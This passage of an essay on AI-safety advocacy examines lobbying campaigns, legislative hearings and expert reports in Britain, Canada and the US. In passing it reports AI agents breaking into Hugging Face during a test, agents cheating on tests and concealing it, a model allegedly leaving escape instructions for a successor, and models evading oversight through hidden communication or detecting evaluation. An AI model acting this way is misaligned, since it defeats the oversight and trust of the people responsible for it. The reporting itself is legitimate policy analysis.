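| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge |
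| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Promised to vote with the climate in mind |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, a speed that only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask matched. Those two had help that ControlAI lacked. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask had some 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI had no insiders among its founders, no celebrities at the start and very little public interest in superintelligence.

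The claim about speed depends on the starting date. García Martínez began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, 20 months before the count, which gives a rate of 75 a year. That would still be fast for three people on an unfamiliar subject, but it would make ControlAI slower than the People's Pledge.

The claim about efficiency is weaker. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year for each person working on Parliament, and lgonza ranks this above all the grassroots campaigns, including Zero Hour. But Zero Hour gained about 45 a year with one or two people in that role, so its rate per person was higher than ControlAI's if it had one and lower, at about 22, if it had two. Both campaigns' rates also leave out work by other people. Zero Hour relied on about 15 people in all, mostly volunteers, and ControlAI had colleagues running its media work and email tool.

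A larger problem is that the supporters agreed to different things. The councillors and voters were not parliamentarians. Joining an all-party group on international development carries almost no political risk for an MP, whereas backing a specific bill can annoy the party leadership. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as demanding because it meant publicly calling for somewhat controversial regulation of a technically complex subject. Zero Hour's request gets the same rating, although Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a text that Parliament could vote on. An MP could sign ControlAI's statement and later oppose every AI bill as the wrong kind of regulation.

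The two campaigns with the biggest results in law also had the most public support. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum. lgonza acknowledges both points and says that many campaigns win support in Parliament but stall before changing the law.

### Canada, the United States and newer figures

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad with even fewer people. By May 2026, one employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had met 18 members of Congress (about 3%) and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. American briefers mostly meet staff, so a campaign there can hold many meetings and still have few legislators to ask for a signature.

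Andrea put the number of lawmakers briefed at 279 in March 2026, and by August ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page put it at more than 400 across Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. The same page lists over 30 Canadian supporters. lgonza had argued that ControlAI must have been the main cause of British politicians speaking out, because politicians elsewhere had not done so. The Canadian signatures support that argument a little, since they appeared after ControlAI started work in Canada, but constant news coverage of AI that year could also explain them.

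In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers made a tougher request, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, had proposed the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. In May, 93 people at Westminster had signed the milder statement. If the two groups largely overlap, most of the people who signed in May were willing to back something much stronger, which would count against the suspicion that their signatures meant little.

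### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It wanted Congress to require private safety audits of the most advanced AI systems, backed by a small government office that could block a system if its audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe, its executive director, drafted this as model legislation in 2024 and revised it in 2025 to appeal more to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on officials.

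In less than two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, the Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It tried to meet most of the staffers responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter. It also held eight group briefings on subjects such as AI in education, cybersecurity and jobs. These reached more than 150 staffers, including people who would never have accepted an invitation to discuss catastrophe.

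Green-Lowe's best evidence of influence is that three offices accepted the Center's edits to their draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more powers, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and assigned new powers to an agency capable of using them. Green-Lowe did not name the offices because naming them would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress, which is reasonable because almost nothing else passed.

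The other evidence is more indirect. The Center endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help stop terrorists from ordering bioweapon DNA by post. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman whom the Center had endorsed as a candidate, later wrote to the heads of AI companies in language that echoed the Center's questionnaire. This is weak evidence, because many groups were then asking companies about the same voluntary promises. Green-Lowe's report that senior staff kept coming back for advice is stronger evidence. Green-Lowe admits that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because that is easier than refusing, but an office has no need to phone such a group afterwards.

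A former employee who wrote reports for the Center concedes that nobody there really knows whether the work had an impact. The Center was building relationships for a later moment, perhaps after an AI accident, when Congress would want a bill and would call people it trusted. It closed before any such moment came, so by that reasoning much of the value of the 406 meetings was lost, unless its staff took their contacts to other groups.

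### Why the Center closed

The Center closed because it could not raise enough money, and people disagree about why funders turned it down. Its former employee had planned to blame a general dislike of advocacy, but changed position after talking to people who knew the funders. They pointed to the Center's own mistakes, saying it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Green-Lowe describes heavy turnover in the same period, when the director was also drafting legislation, recruiting staff and writing every grant application.

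Another explanation is that funders demand more of advocates than of researchers. A poor research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, whereas a poor advocate can make AI safety a partisan issue or help to pass a bad law. Funders also worry that a weak group will use up the time and patience that staffers would have given to a better one.

The Center's supporters replied that a staffer who gets interested in AI will want more meetings. They gave the example of Representative Bill Foster, who attended one of the Center's events and later went to others on AI safety. But Foster is a physicist and may well have gone anyway. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's case for more advocacy, which relies on staffers having almost no time for AI. If a staffer has an hour a year for the subject, a bad half-hour meeting uses up half of it.

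The danger of a bad law is harder to dismiss. Green-Lowe chose Congress over the White House because Congress seldom repeals its own laws, but that would make a mistake as lasting as a victory. Advocates can reduce this risk by writing an expiry date into a bill, though that also gives the industry a fixed date by which to end a good law.

The Center deliberately courted both parties, and its former employee argued that AI would become a political issue with or without safety advocates. Courting both parties may not be enough to prevent polarisation. In 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* examined two other groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which had registered lobbyists in Tennessee before Republican lawmakers there introduced a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. The newspaper presented the effort as left-wing despite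 the bill's Republican sponsors.

### Research or advocacy

A third explanation for the closure is that AI safety funders prefer research out of habit. García Martínez repeats an estimate by the Center's director that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. The Center's former employee thought the ratio was closer to five to one, and guessed that advocacy gets about 2.5% of all AI safety money. Because many grants are private, the employee gave a plausible range of 1% to 15%. More than ten fellowships train people for AI safety research, but none trains them for advocacy. The main funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

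American tax law would cause part of the imbalance even if every funder admired advocates. The Center was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations cannot give to such groups at all. Still, the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for much of this kind of advocacy, including the Center's, and Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, recommended a significant grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. This support makes it harder to blame the Center's closure on prejudice alone.

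A three-to-one ratio does not show that the balance between research and advocacy is wrong. A hundred briefers could draw on one good study of how to test AI models, and a field full of advocates but with nothing specific to propose would soon annoy staffers. García Martínez, who wants much more advocacy, puts little weight on the ratio and argues from experience instead. Parliamentarians were surprised to learn basic facts that researchers had known for years, such as that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users. More papers would not have helped, because nobody in those offices was reading the existing ones.

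Whether people would seek a law now or wait depends largely on how soon they expect very powerful AI. Those who think it could arrive within five years have little time for more research and may accept a flawed law over none, while those who expect it in 30 years can wait for better proposals and have more reason to fear a bad law that Congress never repeals. The quality of the advocates matters just as much, and the Center's history suggests that good ones are hard to find and train quickly. ControlAI's history suggests otherwise, since its briefers also began with little policy experience, but its request was much simpler. A newcomer can learn to explain a four-sentence statement faster than an audit regime with liability rules.

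### What signatures and meetings measure

A signature shows that a politician was willing to put his or her name to a claim in public, but not how much he or she cares about it. It has some value even if the politician barely understood the claim, because colleagues can see it and journalists can ask about it. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings, at most one for every six signatories, and 11 MPs backed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft. The politicians who speak or propose something probably help the campaign more than the other hundred signatories.

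Counting signatures also gives every politician equal weight. ControlAI has mostly recruited backbenchers and peers, who can raise a subject but do not decide government policy, so one minister would matter more than dozens of them. Elections can also reduce support. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election because its members all belonged to the party that lost. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, so one party's defeat should not reduce their number as sharply, though individual supporters will still retire or lose their seats.

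Meeting counts mainly measure effort and access. The Center's 406 meetings included many repeat visits to the same staffers, which may have been the most useful part of its work, but a fourth conversation with a committee lawyer counts the same as a courtesy meeting with an intern. The three edits, probably the Center's most concrete achievement, would not appear in a count of meetings or signatures. If funders reward what they can count, they will favour campaigns like ControlAI's over quiet work on the text of bills, whichever does more to change the law.

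## What can expert testimony at hearings do?

Testimony is a formal statement to a legislative committee. Unlike a private briefing, it normally becomes public, so anyone can read what an expert told lawmakers and what the lawmakers asked. It is still hard to know whether the lawmakers learned anything.

### How a hearing works

In the US Congress, a committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and picks most of the witnesses. The minority party usually chooses one. Each witness submits a written statement, which can run to dozens of pages, and then has about five minutes to summarise it. Each member has about five minutes for questions and answers, and can send more questions in writing afterwards. Witnesses from outside government must also disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments when they testify before the House.

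A party without a majority has little control over hearings. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange it. One of the 23 written questions to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. A company can answer such a letter vaguely, but a member at a hearing can ask again.

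British and Canadian committees follow somewhat different rules.

| | US Congress | UK House of Commons | Canadian House of Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses witnesses | The chair, usually with one place for the minority's choice | Committee members, often from people who have sent written evidence | Committee members, from lists that the parties submit |
| Opening speech | About five minutes | Usually none | Usually about five minutes |
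| Questions | About five minutes per member | Members divide the topics among themselves | Timed rounds shared among the parties |
| Afterwards | A transcript, but often no report | A transcript and usually a report | A transcript and often a report |
| Government's reply | None required | Expected within two months | Due within 120 days if the committee asks for one |

British committees usually begin an inquiry by inviting written evidence from anyone, so even an academic with no contacts at Westminster can put an argument on the record. Avin and colleagues did this with their submission on extreme risks. The committee then chooses whom to question in person.

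The government's reply is useful because ministers must at least explain why they disagree. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London tracked the recommendations of seven Commons committees and found that the government accepted about 40% of them. Committees have found it harder to influence AI policy. In 2023 the Commons science and technology committee listed a possible threat to human life among the challenges of AI governance and urged ministers to announce an AI bill that November. Ministers replied in writing but did not introduce a bill.

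### Getting invited, and why it is worth accepting

Committee staff often have to find witnesses quickly, so they turn to people they have met, people whose work they know and people in the news. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" that September included the president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), the nonprofit that had investigated the break-in, and the head of Apollo Research, which ran an experiment on scheming that ControlAI describes in its briefings. Experts whose work is less obviously relevant to a hearing probably need to know the staff beforehand, and private briefings are one way to meet them.

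The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, also invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it received the invitation only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Five days is short notice, but a company that can get dozens of private meetings also has little reason to send its chief executive to answer questions on camera about a break-in.

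A small nonprofit can't meet that many members, but testimony lets it reach the press and the staff of offices that never replied to its emails. A hearing also puts its claims next to those of other witnesses, who may disagree. But the expert can't choose the questions or correct a misunderstanding after the member's time runs out. Members also have to ask their questions in public, so a senator who would tell a visitor "I don't understand how these models work" may prefer to read out a staffer's question.

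### The Senate hearings of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models, set safety standards and require independent audits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review before release, like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed licensing the technology and wanted rules for its riskier uses.

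Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the regulator. Altman said he preferred his current job, and Kennedy asked him for other names. Kennedy was probably half joking, but the exchange shows how readily a legislator will turn to a company for expertise when nobody closer to the legislature has it.

In July the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and asked for testing and auditing of new models. Bengio called for international cooperation and research on defences. Russell proposed that regulators take a system off the market if it did certain things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers.

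In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that included an independent body to license advanced AI, much as several witnesses had suggested. The hearings may well have shaped this proposal, since the senators had spent the summer asking witnesses how licensing would work. Congress never enacted it. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers three years later, there was no federal licensing body to respond.

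The published record of hearings makes it easy to see when a witness changes position. Altman supported licensing in his 2023 testimony, and critics suspected at the time that it appealed to OpenAI because it would burden smaller competitors. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models. The public couldn't compare the two statements if he had made them privately in a senator's office.

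### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow and stiff for AI, so he held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023. The first brought Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and other technology executives to the Capitol, along with trade unionists, civil rights leaders and researchers. More than 60 senators came, a far bigger audience than a briefer gets by visiting one office at a time.

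The press and public could not attend the forum. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that billionaires were lobbying senators behind closed doors without having to answer questions in public. Hawley stayed away, objecting that the Senate was asking the largest companies how to regulate them while shutting the public out. Schumer replied that people would speak more frankly in private, that critics of the industry were also present, and that later forums would include others. A forum that December covered "doomsday scenarios", and its guests included the head of MIRI.

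The reply answers the complaint about the guest list better than the complaint about secrecy. Critics of the companies did get to speak, but voters couldn't see how senators responded, and nobody could later hold an executive to an exact answer. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap. Its most specific request was for $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI, and it left most questions of regulation to the committees. Supporters of stricter rules thought the companies had got what they wanted. The roadmap is consistent with that explanation, but it could equally reflect that both parties agree more readily to fund AI research than to regulate AI.

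### The Canadian hearings

ControlAI says its work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. If so, briefings can produce public testimony as well as signatures. The hearings came after ControlAI began holding meetings there, but news coverage could explain them as easily as it could explain the Canadian signatures.

A Canadian committee studies a subject when one member proposes it and the others agree, so ControlAI needed at least one legislator to propose the study and several more to support it. The claim that ControlAI's briefings led to the study would be much stronger if the member who proposed it said so. It would also help to know whether the committee recommended anything and how the government replied. A hearing gives advocates a chance to persuade a committee, but even if their briefings lead to one, their testimony could fail to persuade anyone.

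### The Sanders briefing

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a one-hour private briefing for senators of both parties. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, Curi (2026) quotes the invitation, in which Sanders cited the public resignation of an Anthropic employee and told colleagues that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions".

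Sanders chose a very different guest list from Schumer's. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. This avoided Warren's objection to the first forum, but it also meant senators would hear mostly from people who were already worried. Cotra was the most useful choice for a sceptical senator, because an investigator can explain what the agents did without first settling how likely extinction is.

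There seems to be no public count of how many senators attended, let alone how many Republicans, so it's hard to say whether attendance was bipartisan or only the invitations were. Afterwards, Tegmark called for an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves drugs, and said lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He had just given the briefing, though, and speakers tend to think their talks went well.

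A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders, who hosted the experts, had already backed a pause on AI development in August, so any effect they had would have been on the other senators in the room.

### The hearing on rogue AI

Hawley's hearing was public and took place two weeks after the Sanders briefing. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page has the written testimony, and several news organisations reported what the witnesses said at the hearing.

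At a Senate hearing after the OpenAI hack, Chris Painter of METR described the break-in. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply when the hacker is software. He recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody can show it was careless.

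Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, was more restrained, saying that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but not necessarily inventing new ones. An AI system tried thousands of passwords in one attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed because the utility had changed the default ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, gave the broadest warning. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and gave them about a 50% chance of automating that research by the end of 2028. Humans would then depend on AI systems to explain what is happening, like a board of directors whose company consists entirely of those systems. He argued that mistakes would also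 become harder to notice, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and their written reasoning is becoming less informative.

Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency. METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent six days at OpenAI. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs. Kokotajlo also asked for the government to make companies use less of their computing power on AI research, citing estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs that way and suggesting 10% as an example.

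A senator could act on the first request fairly easily, by drafting a rule on incident reports and investigators' access. The second would require defining AI research, measuring how much computing power goes into it and stopping companies from relabelling it. A witness can propose a limit in five minutes but can't explain how to enforce it, so longer explanations have to go in writing. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), for instance, supports the claim that AI is speeding up its own development by measuring how much faster Claude could make code for training a small model run. The speedup was three times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026.

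The senators' responses were mixed. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, a position close to President Trump's, while fellow Republican Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting and industry transparency. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, though Gary Peters worried that America would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government censoring the internet would let rogue agents operate freely. He also asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways humans could not read. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen this in one OpenAI model the year before.

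Hawley's own plans are difficult to credit to the witnesses, because he had announced a bill on liability for AI agents the day before the hearing and used the session to promote it. This was a tactical use of expertise, to support a position he already held. In early December three House members released a draft bill with several provisions close to what the witnesses had asked for, including limits on the pace of AI development. But none of them sat on the Senate subcommittee, and by then many other people were making similar proposals.

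### Hearings since September

On 5 October, former AI researchers and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before the New York City Council. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that the companies could not say how large the risk of losing control was. It is useful for legislators to hear this directly, and a company might have avoided admitting it in a prepared statement. A former OpenAI researcher also warned the council that safety fixes might be "duct tape". Kokotajlo had used the same phrase in the Senate five days earlier, which suggests that a good phrase can spread between legislatures faster than a technical report.

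Congress then returned to AI's benefits in a hearing on 1 December. The hearing's title, listed in the House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026), includes the claim that AI is improving American lives and advancing discovery. The subcommittee heard from a co-founder of a biotechnology company, the founder of a space research company, the head of an organisation called A11yVets and the mathematician Terence Tao. Its chair, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican like Hawley. Each chair's choice of subject largely determined which experts testified, so a House member who attended only Obernolte's hearing and a senator who attended only Hawley's could form very different ideas of what experts think about AI.

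The same week, members of both parties angrily questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips reaching China. The sessions were not about AI risk, but they showed that committees have a power no briefer has, which is to issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely. They also expected more hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs, who will choose most of the witnesses.

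Another hearing, on AI, encryption and preparations for a major incident, is due on 10 December. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* notice lists among the witnesses the chief executive of Dragos, the company that sent Gaudette to the Senate. Committees seem to return to organisations that have already supplied a reliable witness.

### Do lawmakers learn from hearings?

Many people regard hearings as theatre, in which members give prepared speeches for the cameras and the chair picks like-minded witnesses. Political scientists have found a good deal of evidence for this view.

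*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, draws on data the three assembled on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, about ten witnesses per hearing. It finds that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and which outsiders they ask. Mclaren's summary of the paper, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, singles out partisan incentives as the most important influence. Ban, Park and You's later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, argues that close competition for control of government gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what Congress hears. On this account, the main distortion happens when the chair chooses the witnesses, before anyone testifies.

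Park also studied the speeches in a 2021 article, using 12,820 transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016. People rated a sample of members' statements for grandstanding, meaning talk aimed at sending a political message instead of gathering information, and a computer model learned to score the rest. Members with less power over legislation grandstanded more, especially those in the minority party when the other party held both Congress and the presidency, as Republicans did in autumn 2026.

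The organisation behind an expert matters too. Thomas Maher and colleagues counted 15,506 appearances by social scientists before Congress from 1946 to 2016. Economists testified far more often than other social scientists, and social scientists increasingly spoke for think tanks. Similarly, only one of the five witnesses on Hawley's panel came from a university. A committee may never invite a computer scientist who does excellent research but has no organisation to promote it, answer the committee's emails and prepare a statement within days.

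Hearings may still teach lawmakers something. Ban and her co-authors also found that some types of witness supply more analysis than others, so the choice of witnesses affects both the quality and the political slant of what Congress hears. Their book opens with a Senate hearing on the coronavirus in early 2020. The chairman, Lamar Alexander, still thought most Americans were at low risk, but the committee called four witnesses to explain what the disease might do. Legislators likewise have to ask about advanced AI before they know how bad it will be.

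A hearing may inform staff and other members even if its chair mainly wants publicity. Staff have to read the written statements to prepare their members' questions, so a hearing gives overworked staffers a deadline and a reason to spend longer on AI. Other members also see that a colleague thought the subject worth a hearing, and some may pay more attention to it as a result. These effects are plausible, but a transcript wouldn't show them.

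Experts probably have the most influence on details that a member has not yet settled. Hawley, the chairman, already agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage their agents cause. But the bill he announced would make companies liable for reckless design, while Roll Call reports that Ohm urged strict liability. Under Hawley's bill, the victim of a rogue agent would have to prove that the company had behaved recklessly, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. If the bill changed from recklessness to strict liability, that would be better evidence that Hawley had learned from Ohm than compliments at the hearing.

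## What can written assessments do?

In a written assessment, experts can set out the evidence at greater length than in five minutes at a hearing. A legislator can also return to it when a bill arrives months later, if someone in the office has read it. Three kinds are common: large reviews in which many experts summarise the research, short notes that a parliamentary library prepares for a debate, and policy briefs in which a university or think tank recommends what the government should do.

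The main international review of AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The House of Lords Library wrote a short note for a January 2026 debate on keeping advanced AI under control. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) offered the British government a policy brief, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, three months before it hosted the first global AI safety summit.

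| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | House of Lords Library note | *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | More than 30 researchers | Library staff | Five researchers from two organisations |
| Occasion | A new edition about once a year | One debate | A coming summit |
| Length | About 150 pages before the references, with a three-page summary | A 15-minute read | About 45 pages, with a four-page summary |
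| Policy advice | None | A list of other groups' proposals | Nine specific recommendations |

### How experts produce the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The secretariat comes from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

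More than 100 experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, but only about 30 of them write it. The writers send early drafts to subject specialists, then a combined draft to a much wider group. That group includes a panel of representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, such as the European Union and the United Nations. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies also comment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers must consider the comments but may reject them, so no government or company can delete a finding.

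A government can still refuse to endorse the result. The United States backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to sign the final version, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). Bengio called the refusal "largely symbolic". It doesn't change the science, but a Republican staffer may be slower to cite a report that the president's officials would not sign.

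The assessment recommends no policies. This makes it easier for people who disagree about regulation to work on it together, and harder for a politician to dismiss it as lobbying. But it also means that its 150 pages give a staffer no draft legislation to work from. The second edition is also narrower than the first, covering only risks from the most capable systems and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

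Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though some of those abilities were improving. A senator preparing for the September hearing on rogue AI would have found nothing in the report about the break-in at Hugging Face. The team can publish shorter updates between editions, as it did in October 2025.

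### The evidence dilemma

Anyone writing AI laws faces what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, and researchers need time to find out what harm the systems do. Legislators who act early may pass rules that do nothing or make matters worse, and then be stuck with them, but if they wait for clear evidence, the harm may already have happened. The 2026 edition includes four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Legislators have time to wait if progress stagnates but not if it accelerates, and the report treats both as plausible.

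California's legislature has already cited the dilemma in debating a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then asked a group of experts for a report, which came out in June 2025. A month later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed a successor bill. Some critics thought the evidence too thin to justify regulation, and legislative staff responded by quoting the first edition of the International AI Safety Report on the risks of both waiting and acting.

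This was a tactical use of research, because the bill's author, Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047 and did not need persuading. The California experts' report probably did more to shape the bill, since it contained recommendations. SB 53 required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Wiener's office presents it as enacting the experts' advice in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The committee also added yearly outside audits from 2030, again citing the experts. But a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53*, records that legislators had since dropped the audits to satisfy opponents. Newsom signed the bill that September, so the experts' advice became law without one of its more demanding parts.

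### Citing the report in Westminster

Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, cited the 2026 edition in the House of Lords on 3 February, the day it came out. He said its key finding was that AI capabilities were improving faster than anticipated, and asked for a commission of experts on superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). The report's summary is more cautious, describing progress as rapid but uneven and saying it could slow by 2030. The minister, Lord Leong, replied by describing the AI Security Institute's testing and did not mention a commission.

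Tarassenko had called for a commission five days earlier, in another debate recorded in Hansard (2026), after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, so it was not the report that persuaded him. He probably needed it less than almost anyone else in the chamber, but it gave him a new reason to repeat the call.

Critics of the government can use the report too. A witness before a UK Parliament committee complained that ministers had no plans to deal comprehensively with the risks in "their own International AI Safety Report". Although the report contains no recommendations for ministers, the complaint is effective because Britain helped to commission the report.

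Bengio told Booth, a journalist at TIME, that opinion and theory drove the debate about AI risk when governments commissioned the first report, and that the discussion is now much more mature. The exchange in the Lords supports this a little, since Tarassenko could cite a large international review instead of one scientist's worries. But Leong gave Tarassenko much the same answer about testing as he had given other peers in January.

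### The Library's note

Lord Fairfax opened the January debate by asking about a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that AI systems might one day evade human control. The House of Lords Library explains in its note that loss of control can be passive, when people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much. It can also be active, when the system itself works to undermine human control. The note also covers what British governments have done about the risk and what outside groups propose, and it suggests further reading.

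Ten of the note's 44 references are to the International AI Safety Report or its October update. Most peers who encounter the report probably do so through a few paragraphs from someone at the Library who has read it. A 150-page review can therefore be worth writing even if hardly any legislators open it.

The Library endorses none of the proposals it lists, but its selection affects what a peer learns. The note sets out proposals from the Ada Lovelace Institute, ControlAI, RAND and the Center for AI Safety, all of which want more safeguards. It mentions that experts disagree about the risk, but describes no organisation that opposes new rules. The debate was about safety, which explains the selection, but a peer who read only this note would learn little about the case for waiting to regulate.

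The former AI minister Viscount Camrose was the only speaker in the debate to mention the note, according to Hansard (2026). He called it "very helpful" and said the Library had needed to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for AI with roughly human abilities. But the note defines AI and superintelligent AI, not AGI, so Camrose may have misremembered it or had another paper in mind.

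Material from outside groups was easier to spot. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings for the claim that no technical solution was in sight. One peer said that AI was grown rather than built, and another quoted Amodei's 3% guess. Both points appear regularly in ControlAI's briefings, though the peers could have picked them up elsewhere. Another two used a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body. Advocates supply lines that a speaker can use, whereas a neutral note mostly supplies background, which speakers tend not to credit. Counting mentions therefore probably understates the Library's influence.

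Speakers also choose which parts of a document to quote. The Library quoted a December report in which the AI Security Institute found that some of the abilities AI would need to evade control "are improving". Three weeks after the debate, Lord Hunt, who wanted an international moratorium on superintelligence, quoted what seems to be the same report on "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The two quotations give very different impressions of how worried the Institute was.

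### Policy briefs

A policy brief takes far fewer people to produce. Janjeva and colleagues came from two organisations, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which is part of Britain's national institute for AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Five named colleagues commented on their drafts. Because they had no international panel to consult, they could publish in time for the summit and choose their own recommendations.

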